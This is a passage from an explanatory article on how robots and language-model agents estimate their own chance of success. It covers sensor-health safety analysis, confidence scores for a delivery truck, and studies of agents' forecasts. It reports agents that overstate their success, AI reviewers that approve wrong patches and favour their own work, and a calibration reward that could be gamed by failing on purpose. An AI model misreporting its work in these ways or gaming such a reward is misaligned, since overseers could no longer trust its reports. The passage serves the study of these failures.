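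Braman and Murray leave the probabilities in this example as symbols, so the following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the sensor is in good health 95% of the time, a good sensor has a 1% chance of becoming poor at each step, and the health estimate is right 98% of the time. Then $a$ = 0.02, $W$ = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, $Q$ = 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 and $u$ = 0.02. For a five-step task, the probability of becoming unsafe is 9.1%. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

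| Accuracy of health estimate | Becomes unsafe | Stops safely | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 82.5% |
| 99% | 4.7% | 8.6% | 86.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 8.7% | 91.3% |

Raising the estimate's accuracy by one percentage point raises the chance of mission success by more than four points here, because the estimate has to be right at all five steps. Even with a perfect estimate, the chance of success is 91.3%, because the sensor may be in poor health.

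The type of error also matters. If a false alarm only made the robot stop, the chance of becoming unsafe at 98% accuracy would fall from 9.1% to 0.17%, but the chance of completing the task would still be 82.5%. A designer who cares mainly about safety should therefore reduce missed faults first, but completing more missions also requires reducing false alarms.

Braman and Murray's larger example is a device that turns to a precise orientation using two sensors. It uses the first, more accurate sensor if it estimates that this sensor's health is GOOD. Otherwise it uses the second sensor if that one seems GOOD, or both if both seem FAIR. In all other cases it stops. The turn takes five steps, and the device then holds its position for another five. Braman and Murray calculated the failure probability of each stage for several levels of error in the health estimates.

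*Probabilistic Safety Analysis of Sensor-Driven Hybrid Automata* gives a fuller account of the method and extends it to missions with several stages. A mission fails if any stage it reaches fails. Stopping safely ends the mission but doesn't count as a failure. The paper also describes a rover that chooses between two destinations based on its estimated health and can't reverse the choice. If its health is FAIR but the estimate is GOOD, the rover sets off faster than is safe.

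The calculation grows quickly because every quantity has both an actual and an estimated value. Two sensors with three levels of health each give 81 combinations, and five give 59,049. Designers can reduce the number of combinations by merging several sensors into one measure of overall health, or they can estimate the answer by simulating many runs, as a delivery robot can do with its own plan.

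The method assumes that errors in different sensors' health estimates are independent, so it multiplies their probabilities. If two sensors are faulty and each health estimate has a 2% chance of missing the fault, the calculated chance of missing both is 0.04%. If murky water caused both errors, the chance could be as high as 2%. The method also treats errors at successive steps as independent, given the actual state. For a good sensor whose health estimate has a 2% chance of being wrong at each step, this gives a 9.6% chance of at least one error in five steps. If each error lasted for the whole task, the chance would be only 2%.

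The method takes the accuracy of the estimates as an input, so someone has to measure it by testing or simulation. *Probabilistic Safety Analysis of Sensor-Driven Hybrid Automata* acknowledges that this is difficult and recommends using the failure probability as a relative value. A relative value is enough to decide whether a better sensor is worth buying, but not to show that a mission meets a 5% limit. That would require an independent check, such as having a diver inspect some of the chains the robot has recorded as clean.

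## A delivery robot that reports confidence in its own plan

The underwater robot calculated a range for its chance of causing damage and used it to choose a plan. Other robots report such an estimate to a person, who decides whether the mission should go ahead. That person may know little about the robot's software, and robots often fail in ways people wouldn't expect from watching them succeed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for these reports called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. Machine self-confidence here means a set of scores that a program computes about its own planning.

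The running example is a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors help the truck estimate where the gang is. A human dispatcher can approve or cancel each delivery before it starts, but can't control the truck.

### The delivery as a decision problem

The truck plans with a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, probabilities and rewards. A state is the positions of the truck and the gang, and the actions are to go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the truck reached its current state. The designers choose the rewards to reflect what they want the truck to do. The truck loses 100 points for each time step on the road and 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000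 if it reaches its destination.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a solver is a program that searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. On a small road network, an exact solver can find the best action for every state. This takes too long on a large network, so the truck uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures from the current state to a limited depth and finds an approximate policy.

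The expected reward itself would make a poor confidence report. It is an average, so it hides how widely the outcomes vary. Its size is also arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten would change the number but not the best policy. Israelsen and colleagues propose five scores instead:

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Expected outcome | Does the plan usually lead to results the user would accept? |
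| Solver quality | How good is the plan compared with one from a more powerful solver? |
| Model and data validity | Does the model match the real world? |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the model and its rewards express what the user wants? |
| Past experience | How did this robot, or a similar one, do on similar tasks? |

They give full methods only for expected outcome and solver quality.

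### Scoring the expected outcome

To score the expected outcome, the truck simulates its policy many times and records the total reward of each run. It compares these totals with a standard $z^*$, the lowest total the user would accept. Let $U$ be the average amount by which the runs exceed the standard, counting runs below it as zero, and let $L$ be the average shortfall, counting runs above it as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

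$$I_O = \frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

The confidence score ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run exceeds it. If the standard is zero points, the truck has to reach its destination within ten steps without getting caught.

Suppose the truck simulates 100 deliveries. In 60 of them, it arrives after four steps on the road and earns 600 points. In the other 40, the gang catches it after three steps, and it ends with −1,300 points. Then $U$ = 0.6 × 600 = 360 and $L$ = 0.4 × 1,300 = 520, so the score is −0.18. The score is negative even though the truck succeeds in most runs, because its expected losses are larger than its expected gains.

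The score is therefore not the probability of mission success. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, a robot has an even chance of gaining 25 points or losing 5, and its score is 0.67. Any plan that always clears the standard gets a score of 1, however small or large the margin. A simpler version ignores the size of the gains and losses and counts only how often the runs exceed or miss the standard. For the truck, it gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Adding 1 and halving the result recovers the 60% chance of success, which the Brier score can then test against finished deliveries.

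Israelsen and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated deliveries on a typical road network. The truck arrived slightly less often than the gang caught it, so the score was negative. Because the truck's policy was optimal, the low score reflected the difficulty of the task. On other networks, the score rose with the number of escape routes.

Dispatchers may find it hard to set a standard in reward points. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, used a version that works with any outcome the user can rank. They simulated a small aircraft that had 60 seconds to fly past as many of six targets as it could. In 25 flights in calm air, it almost always reached three. In 25 flights in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second, it reached zero to four. If an operator wanted at least three targets, the aircraft would report "very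 good" confidence in calm air and an even chance in the wind.

However, 25 runs is a small sample. A plan that fails 11% of the time would still succeed in all 25 about one time in twenty. The score would then be 1, with no indication of how few runs it was based on.

### Comparing the solver with a better one

A low outcome score can mean that the task is hard or that the truck has planned badly. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' tests, a truck on an easy network got the lowest possible outcome score, −1, because its solver had stopped before finding a good policy. The solver quality score is meant to distinguish a hard task from a bad plan.

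Ideally, the truck would compare its policy with the best possible one, but if it could find that policy, it would use it. Engineers instead choose a trusted solver for the comparison, which can use far more time and computing power than the truck has. They run the solver in advance on many sample tasks and train a surrogate model to predict the rewards the solver would earn on a new task. Israelsen and colleagues used 341 randomly generated road networks and two neural networks, one to predict the average reward and the other to predict the spread of rewards. On a delivery, the truck simulates its own policy and compares the results with the surrogate's prediction.

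The comparison uses the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For two bell curves with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_t$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_t$, where $c$ is the truck's own solver and $t$ the trusted one,

$$H^2 = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_c\sigma_t}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_t^2}}\;\exp\left(-\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_t)^2}{4(\sigma_c^2+\sigma_t^2)}\right)$$

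This distance doesn't show which solver is better, or whether the difference matters on the scale of the whole task. The score therefore adds a sign and a scaling factor:

$$M = \pm\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_c-\mu_t|}{r_H-r_L}}\;H, \qquad I_S = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}$$

The sign is positive if the truck's own solver has the higher mean. $r_H$ and $r_L$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the surrogate's training data. A score of 1 means the two solvers are equally good, and the score falls towards 0 as the truck's solver gets worse. (The published formulas reverse the sign and divide by 5 instead of multiplying, which contradicts the accompanying text and results. The version here agrees with them.)

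In the example above, the truck's policy succeeded in 60% of runs, with a mean reward of −160 and a standard deviation of about 930. Suppose the trusted solver would succeed 80% of the time with the same gains and losses, for a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 760. If rewards in the training data spanned 4,000 points, then $H$ is about 0.19 and the solver quality score is 0.86. The trusted solver's policy would raise the outcome score from −0.18 to 0.30. Much of the dispatcher's problem is therefore poor planning, and giving the truck more time to plan might help. But it would be hard to tell from a score of 0.86 that a better plan would halve the failures, from 40% to 20%.

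The bell curves are also a rough fit, because deliveries tend to end either well or very badly. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this but found that the approximation usually kept enough information to be useful.

Their tests show why a solver needs checking on each new task. On a network of 13 intersections, tree searches that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked 9 ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, searches of 7 and 10 steps did far worse than a trusted solver that looked 25 ahead. Oddly, a one-step search scored 0.83 there. The researchers suggest that searches of intermediate depth detected enough of the danger to make the truck hesitate, which lowered its score, but not enough to find a way round.

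### High confidence from a wrong model

The truck computes both scores by simulating deliveries with its own model. If the model is wrong, the simulated deliveries are wrong in the same way, and running more of them doesn't correct the error.

Suppose the truck succeeds 90% of the time when the roadside sensors report the gang's position correctly and 30% of the time when they don't. The sensors are 99% reliable in the truck's model, but dust has cut their actual reliability to 70%. With gains of 600 and losses of 1,300 as before, the truck calculates an 89% chance of success and an outcome score of 0.59. The correct figures are 72% and 0.09. The solver quality score may not reveal the error either, because the trusted solver uses the same kind of model.

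Israelsen and colleagues go further in their own example and assume, for simplicity, that the truck always has the gang's exact location. They state that they take perception for granted in their framework, and that an agent can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for."

The model and data validity factor is meant to catch such errors. Israelsen and colleagues suggest logging the truck's states and actions and testing how probable those logs are under its model. They don't give a full method, and the test needs logs that the truck won't have before its first delivery on a new network. Even with logs, the test can only compare the model with what the sensors recorded. If the sensors miss the gang on roads where the model doesn't expect it, the logs will match the model and the test won't catch the error.

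The remaining factors are harder to compute. A score for alignment would have to measure whether the rewards match the user's preferences and whether the model includes everything the user cares about. A truck trained only to be fast and avoid capture might do badly if the user also wanted it to save fuel. Israelsen and colleagues know of no way to check that nothing important is missing.

Past experience could reveal facts that the model leaves out. For instance, high fuel prices might lead the gang to switch from long chases to ambushes. Another truck's record might already show this change, and could lower the confidence of trucks whose models still predict a chase.

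The scores also depend on one another. The outcome score is only as reliable as the solver and the model, and the solver quality score is only as reliable as the model. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the scores side by side, or only the lowest. But model validity has no score yet, so the lowest reported score can still be high when the model is wrong.

### Recalculating after a surprise

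A confidence score computed before departure can also go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) had a robot recalculate its score whenever its observations differed too much from its predictions. They measured the difference with the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. The index runs from 0, for an observation that was almost impossible under the model, to 1, for the most likely one.

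Suppose the model predicts that the robot will have travelled 5 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but it has travelled only 3. The probability of a result further from the prediction is about 0.046. This is below the experiments' threshold of 0.05, so the robot would simulate the rest of its task again from its current position. The check is much like the landers' rejection test, except that the robot recomputes its forecast instead of discarding the reading.

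In the 2023 simulations, a robot delivered cargo to one of three destinations on a map with craters and patches of dust. Recalculating made no difference when the obstacles stayed where the robot expected them. But when they moved after ten time steps, the robot that recalculated made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts than one that kept its original choice. Its confidence rose when obstacles disappeared.

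*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) uses the surprise index as a partial version of the missing model validity factor. The robot computed the index for each of its three position coordinates and took the lowest value. The table shows averages over 20 runs in each condition. The rough ground was a noisy patch in simulation and a row of sandbags for the real robot.

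| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Blocked path missing from the model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index clearly responded to errors in the model, but the high values in the top row suggest that the predicted spread was too wide. If a model's predicted spread is correct, the surprise index for a single coordinate should average about 0.5, and the lowest of three should average no more than that. An average near 0.9 means that the robot usually stayed much closer to the prediction than the predicted spread implied. Such a monitor will raise few false alarms but may miss small faults.

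Each check took about 0.003 seconds, and each recalculation took about 46 seconds. A higher threshold made the robot recalculate more often, which kept its confidence closer to the correct value but took more time. A ground robot can stop while it recalculates, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't. The simulated aircraft in the 2025 study needed about 47 seconds to simulate its flights, most of the length of its 60-second mission.

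Surprise shows that a prediction failed, but not why. In the real-robot experiments, the obstacle was a cardboard box with printed tags that the robot's camera could recognize. The robot added the box to its model, and the new simulations showed that the robot could not get past. If it had not identified the cause, it would have started the simulations from its true position but repeated the same mistake about what lay ahead. The robot also received its position from an accurate motion-capture system in the laboratory. In the field, a surprising position could come from a faulty position sensor, and the robot would need an independent check to tell whether the sensor or the prediction was wrong.

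### How people respond to the reports

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarizes a study in which 255 online workers acted as dispatchers, each approving or cancelling 40 simulated deliveries. Some saw simple ratings based on the outcome score, the solver quality score or both, and others saw no ratings. The workers earned money for successful deliveries, with a heavy penalty for captures and a light one for cancellations. Seeing the ratings strongly improved the dispatchers' results, slightly raised their stated trust in the truck, and barely changed how long they took to decide.

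Israelsen, Ahmed and their co-authors interpret the small rise in trust as a good sign, because the delivery task was hard and the truck often failed. That is plausible, but a better test would be whether people approved more deliveries when the truck's actual chance of success was higher.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants guided a simulated robot past craters and debris. They could let it drive itself, drive it by hand or abort the mission. Before some missions, the robot reported its confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". These reports were based on simulations for some participants and random for others.

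Missions failed significantly less often with simulation-based reports than with no reports. Participants also aborted more missions, which probably explains some of the avoided failures. Their trust did not rise significantly. It depended far more on how well the robot drove, and was much lower when the robot chose half of its moves at random.

A participant started each mission with 5 points, lost all of them if the mission failed and lost 3 for aborting. Leaving manual driving aside, aborting was the better choice when the robot's chance of success was below 40%. A participant who saw a probability could have applied that rule directly, but one who saw only "bad" confidence couldn't tell whether the chance was above or below 40%. The thresholds for the labels also vary between studies. On a scale from −1 to 1, "very good" started at 0.75 in this study and at 0.5 in the aircraft study,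 so an operator who moved from one system to the other could easily misread the report.

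## Language-model agents that predict their own success

The delivery truck estimated its chance of success by simulating its plan. An agent built on a language model usually has no model of its task to run, so people ask it for a probability, and it generates one as it does other text. The number may not come from a calculation, but people can still score it against outcomes.

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where success is easy to score. An agent reads a description of a fault or a missing feature, edits the code and submits its changes, called a patch. Tests that the agent never sees then show whether the patch works. Such tests often don't exist in everyday use, so a reliable forecast of the agent's success would be valuable.

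### Forecasts before and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of hard programming tasks. On average, each task requires changing 107 lines across four files. A second copy of the same model estimated the first copy's chance of success, so the two had the same abilities and differed only in the information they had.

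Before the work began, the judge could read the task and the code but could not run or change anything. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch. In a variant of the after-work condition, the judge was instructed to look for bugs before giving a probability.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
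| Average forecast for the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC for the finished patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast was far too high. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks gave at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks gave less than a 30% chance.

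The forecasts were also poor at separating successes from failures. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts for finished patches clustered near 100% whether the patches succeeded or failed, and its AUROC was barely above chance.

All three models ranked the tasks by chance of success slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had more information afterward. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the judge gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy patch, the judge raised its forecast to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard.

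The evidence for this pattern is weak. GPT-5.2-Codex's 95% confidence intervals for AUROC overlap heavily, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Gemini 3 Pro solved only 22 tasks, so its ranking depends on very few successes. The pattern appeared in all three models, but the results are not independent because the models worked on the same 100 tasks. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, since gaps of 34 to 55 percentage points are far too large to be due to chance.

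### Confidence that falls for good and bad work alike

Kaddour and colleagues also had a judge read the record of each attempt when the attempt was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. If the judge's confidence dropped mainly during attempts that were going wrong, an operator could stop those attempts early and save the cost of finishing them.

Between the first and last checkpoints, the average forecast fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this brought the average closer to the true success rate and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.32 to 0.19. But its AUROC stayed at about 0.53, because its confidence fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 46 points on successful attempts and 38 on failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception,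 as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

The judge may simply have been reacting to unfinished work, since every attempt is incomplete at that stage. This would also explain why Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts averaged 17% near the end of the work but 61% once the patch was finished.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), an earlier study, found the opposite trend. It used 499 tasks from an easier collection and asked the working agent itself, after every action, how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models tested, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved the ranking of successes above failures, but it then rose gradually on the other tasks too. By the later steps, their AUROC was lower than at the start. Neither rising nor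 falling confidence, therefore, reliably indicated how an attempt was going.

Experience of failure helped only some models. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could solve about half of them. All the models kept overestimating their chances, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of them and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were reasonable given the probabilities they stated, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chances.

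### Looking for bugs, and simple rescaling

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, telling the models to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. A judge without this instruction gave the patch an 85% chance of working because the one-line change resembled the code around it. The judge looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that a later function would still leave the identifier out. Looking for bugs took almost twice as many steps as the ordinary review and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

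The average forecasts were all too high, so lowering them was bound to improve calibration. The instruction added information only if it lowered forecasts more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by nearly the same amount on both, 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 5 and 18. These larger differences suggest that the instruction helped those two models distinguish good patches from bad ones, but with so few tasks neither difference was statistically significant.

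A simple formula can lower forecasts without another review. Platt scaling replaces each forecast $p$ with

$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p) + b\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\sigma$ is the same squeezing function as in the walking robot's gate, and $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to past tasks with known outcomes. With illustrative values of $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = −0.82, a forecast of 95% becomes 44%, 73% becomes 35% and 50% becomes 31%. The order stays the same as long as $a$ is positive, so the AUROC can't change.

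For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.01, against 0.30 for the bug-hunting judge, but the rescaled forecasts were no better for deciding which patches to check. When forecasts contain little information, the best-fitting formula moves nearly all of them close to the overall success rate, so they resemble those of the forecaster who always said 50%. The correction also works only for similar tasks. If the same agent moved to easier work and succeeded 80% of the time, the formula would make its forecasts much too low.

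### Training confidence against the final outcome

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model to produce better confidence estimates instead of rescaling them afterwards. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and it worked in three text-based settings: household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At every step, it wrote an action and its confidence that the whole task would succeed.

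Training rewarded each stated confidence $c$ according to the final outcome $Y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

This is 1 minus the Brier penalty. If the true chance of success at that step is $p$, the average reward is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] + (1-p)\bigl[1-c^2\bigr] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = p$, so stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. With a true chance of 30%, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 30%, 0.70 for stating 0% and 0.43 for stating 90%. The similar reward $1 - |c - Y|$ encourages exaggeration. With the same 30% chance, its average is 0.58 for stating 30% and 0.70 for stating 0%.

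An agent that can influence the outcome could get the maximum Brier reward of 1 by always failing on purpose and stating a 0% chance of success. Hathidara's live training therefore also rewarded success at the task. The success rate on the household chores stayed at about 20%, so there was no sign that the agent had learned to fail predictably.

Hathidara first trained the model on recorded attempts and tested its confidence on other recordings. The table gives the AUROC for predicting the final outcome from a single step.

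| Predictor | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Trained confidence, with step number and length removed | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |
| Token entropy before training | 0.741 | 0.667 | 0.806 |

Training improved the stated confidence. The tenth of steps on which the trained model was most confident belonged to successful attempts about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 times before training. The form of the reward had little effect on ranking, since exaggerated probabilities can still be in the right order. In WebShop, even the exaggerating reward gave an AUROC of 0.839, statistically indistinguishable from 0.864 for the Brier reward.

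### What the trained agent had learned

In two of the three settings, though, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained confidence. Successful attempts end when the agent reaches its goal, while failing ones tend to run longer. In the live ALFWorld runs, successes made up 20% of attempts but only about 6% of steps, so failing attempts were on average about four times as long as successful ones. An agent at step 40 is therefore probably failing, but by then it has already used most of the effort. The trained confidence still carried some information after Hathidara removed the effect of step number and output length.

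Another baseline is token entropy, the spread of the probabilities that the model already computes for its next piece of text. Before any training, it predicted the outcome better than stated confidence in all three settings, and in ALFWorld it still did so after training. The model's outputs therefore contained information about success that its stated confidence did not reflect. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026), probes of the internal activity of three small open models predicted success on programming and database tasks better than measures based on the models' output.

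Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at household chores, using four variants of the reward. The agent's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

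The first three steps are a better test of foresight because the step number barely predicts the outcome that early. Over those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, before any feedback, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check, the untrained model's most likely output at the first step included a prediction of exactly 50% for all 64 tasks.

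An agent could achieve this by recognizing which tasks are hard or by noticing that the current attempt is going badly. To separate the two, Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. On those comparisons, the early AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. On tasks with mixed results both before and after training, the estimated changes were all slightly negative, though they come from only 7 to 13 tasks. The agent had learned to recognize hard tasks sooner, but showed no detectable improvement at spotting a failing attempt.

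TextWorld appeared to be an exception, because the same-task comparison showed a statistically significant early gain. But the trained agent's AUROC was only 0.51 over the first three steps, and Hathidara could not tell whether the calibration reward had caused the gain.

A forecast of task difficulty can help an operator decide which jobs to give to a person or a stronger model, but not whether to abandon an attempt and start again. Even for choosing jobs, the live training brought little benefit on household chores. On the half of the tasks where the agent's early confidence was highest, it succeeded about 36% of the time before training and 35% to 36% after.

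### Small models and a frontier model

Hathidara's agent was small, and larger models might forecast better. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, an open frontier model about 80 times their size. The tasks required typing commands into a computer terminal, for example to configure a server or repair a program. Each model estimated the probability of success from the task description alone. The researchers averaged five such forecasts per task and compared them with the results of up to 32 real attempts.

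| | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success on TBLite (100 tasks) | 42% | 55% | 73% |
| Overconfidence on TBLite | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |
| Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) | 41 points | 24 points | 15 points |

GLM-5.2 also had a lower Brier score on TBLite (0.21) than the small models (0.30 to 0.40). But it was less overconfident mainly because it succeeded more often. Adding the first two rows gives average forecasts of roughly 80%, 77% and 86%, which differ much less than the success rates. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

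The forecasts varied with difficulty. On the harder collection, Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast fell by about 17 points and its success rate fell by about 20.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify successful attempts. Qwen3.5-9B attempted each TBLite task 32 times, and each model then read the logs and picked the attempt most likely to have succeeded. A random pick would have been right 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have been right 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B was right 54% of the time and GLM-5.2 65%. On one of the harder tasks, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was. Repeated attempts help a small model produce a correct answer, but it may fail to identify which answer is correct.

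### Newer models

Models released in the second half of 2026 succeed at far more tasks, and some of them are less overconfident. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs without seeing the source code, then estimate their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its scores, often by more than 10 points. On two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, it estimated 86% both times.

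Claude Opus 5's typical score in this test was 97%, so a fairly constant guess in the 80s would usually be too low, whether or not the model could tell when it had failed. On a very large program, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

Models' stated confidence on research questions is also accurate in some cases and too high in others. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average confidence of 98.5% on one set of 123 questions but was right on 83% of them. Its confidence was between 90% and 100% on every answer, which left little room to mark doubtful ones. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range. When its confidence was between 90% and 100%, it was right 95% of the time, about as often as it stated, but it was right on only 65% of the 20 answers with confidence in the 80s.

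The most detailed test of newer models, *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulated household in which agents have to find objects, use appliances and finish chores. It ran eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks. Each agent listed the parts of the task it expected to complete and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. The simulator sometimes interfered, for instance by making the agent drop an object.

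Unlike the judges in Kaddour and colleagues' study, all eight models estimated their success more accurately after the work than before it. They were still overconfident afterward, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.35. Before the work, their confidence separated correct lists from incorrect ones fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.87. That is better than on the programming tasks, but the tasks here ranged from waving a hand to chores with several parts, so some were obviously easier than others.

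Misreading evidence then made the agents' forecasts less accurate. In one run, an agent dropped a piece of bread, noticed that its hand was empty and concluded with 88% confidence that it had made progress towards eating the bread. The bread was visible on the floor, and the agent's hunger level had not changed. When agents wrongly reported progress and revised their forecasts at the same time, their estimate of final completion rose by 31 points on average, while forecast accuracy fell by 27 points.

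Yang and colleagues also report an extreme case of calibration without discrimination. Gemini 3.8 Flash's confidence scores barely separated its correct predictions of an action's effect from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.53). After rescaling, its ECE was still only 0.0003, because all the scores had moved into a single bin that matched its average accuracy.

### A judge that shares the worker's errors

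If a model misread the task when writing a patch, it may misread it the same way when reviewing the patch, whether it is writing a test or reading the result. It would then approve the patch because the code matches its mistaken idea of the task.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested whether ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could tell correct patches from wrong ones. The researchers collected wrong patches that the agents had submitted as finished and paired each with a correct patch for the same request from the same model. The ten models then reviewed the patches without knowing which model had written them, and nearly always ran their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of them accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong patches. The other three, all GPT models, were stricter but rejected 41% to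 58% of the correct ones.

These cases were hard because the agent that wrote each wrong patch had already missed the mistake, but these are the mistakes a review needs to catch.

The reviewers also favoured their own work. The GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong patches, but only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The reviewers didn't know whose work they were reading, so a likely reason is that a model finds its own misreading of a task plausible. The bias can be stronger when a model can see that the work is its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own, especially when they had just produced it.

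Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't guarantee an independent judgment, however. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge their own and each other's patches. Both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches 74% and Gemini 3 Pro's 51%, while Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT-5.2-Codex's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT-5.2-Codex's preference for its own patches doesn't necessarily show favouritism, since Gemini 3 Pro shared it and those patches had succeeded more often in the main experiment. Both judges were far too confident about both sets.

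Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Their agreement was weak evidence because they shared an error, as the two frozen sensors on the Airbus did. The models all overestimated their chance of success.

Bayes' rule shows how little a weak review should change a forecast. Suppose that 35% of patches work and that a reviewer accepts 90% of good patches and 80% of bad ones. After an acceptance, the probability that the patch works is

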